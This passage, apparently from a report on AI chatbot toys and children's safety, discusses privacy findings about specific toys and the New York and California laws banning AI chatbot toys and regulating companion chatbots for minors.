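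End-user codes could change every month, so that the provider could connect a child's conversations over a few weeks without building a record that spans years. But someone trying to gain a child's trust slowly might then escape notice. That risk seems acceptable for a toy bear, but it might not be for an app where children can also talk to strangers.

Privacy rules also cover things the model provider would never see. PIRG found in 2026 that Curio's rocket and Ropet's robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also photographed a researcher while in a mode that is supposed to prevent it from taking pictures. In March, two senators had asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump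 Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

### The new toy and chatbot laws

New York and California have chosen to ban toys with built-in AI chatbots temporarily rather than wait for complaints. On 24 November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling them, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). The ban takes effect 90 days after signing, in late February 2027, so it does not cover the 2026 Christmas season. A California law will soon ban sales of such toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

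Both states also passed broader laws on chatbots and minors. New York's prohibits companies from offering certain unsafe features to minors, and the governor signed it in October (Holt, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, 2026). California's governor signed 13 bills on children's online safety in September, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots (CalMatters, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

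Adults in crisis get some protection from older laws. Since January 2026 California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service. New York introduced a similar rule in late 2025. The California law applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to the public. For a companion app built on another firm's model, this is normally the app's developer.

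New York's toy ban likewise lists the activities of toy makers, distributors and shops. A model provider that only answers requests from a toy maker's server does none of those things, so the ban probably doesn't require it to find out where the toys are. Bramble's maker would have to stop selling bears in New York, but a grandmother could buy one in New Jersey and give it to a child in Manhattan. The model provider would see the same kind of questions from the same server.
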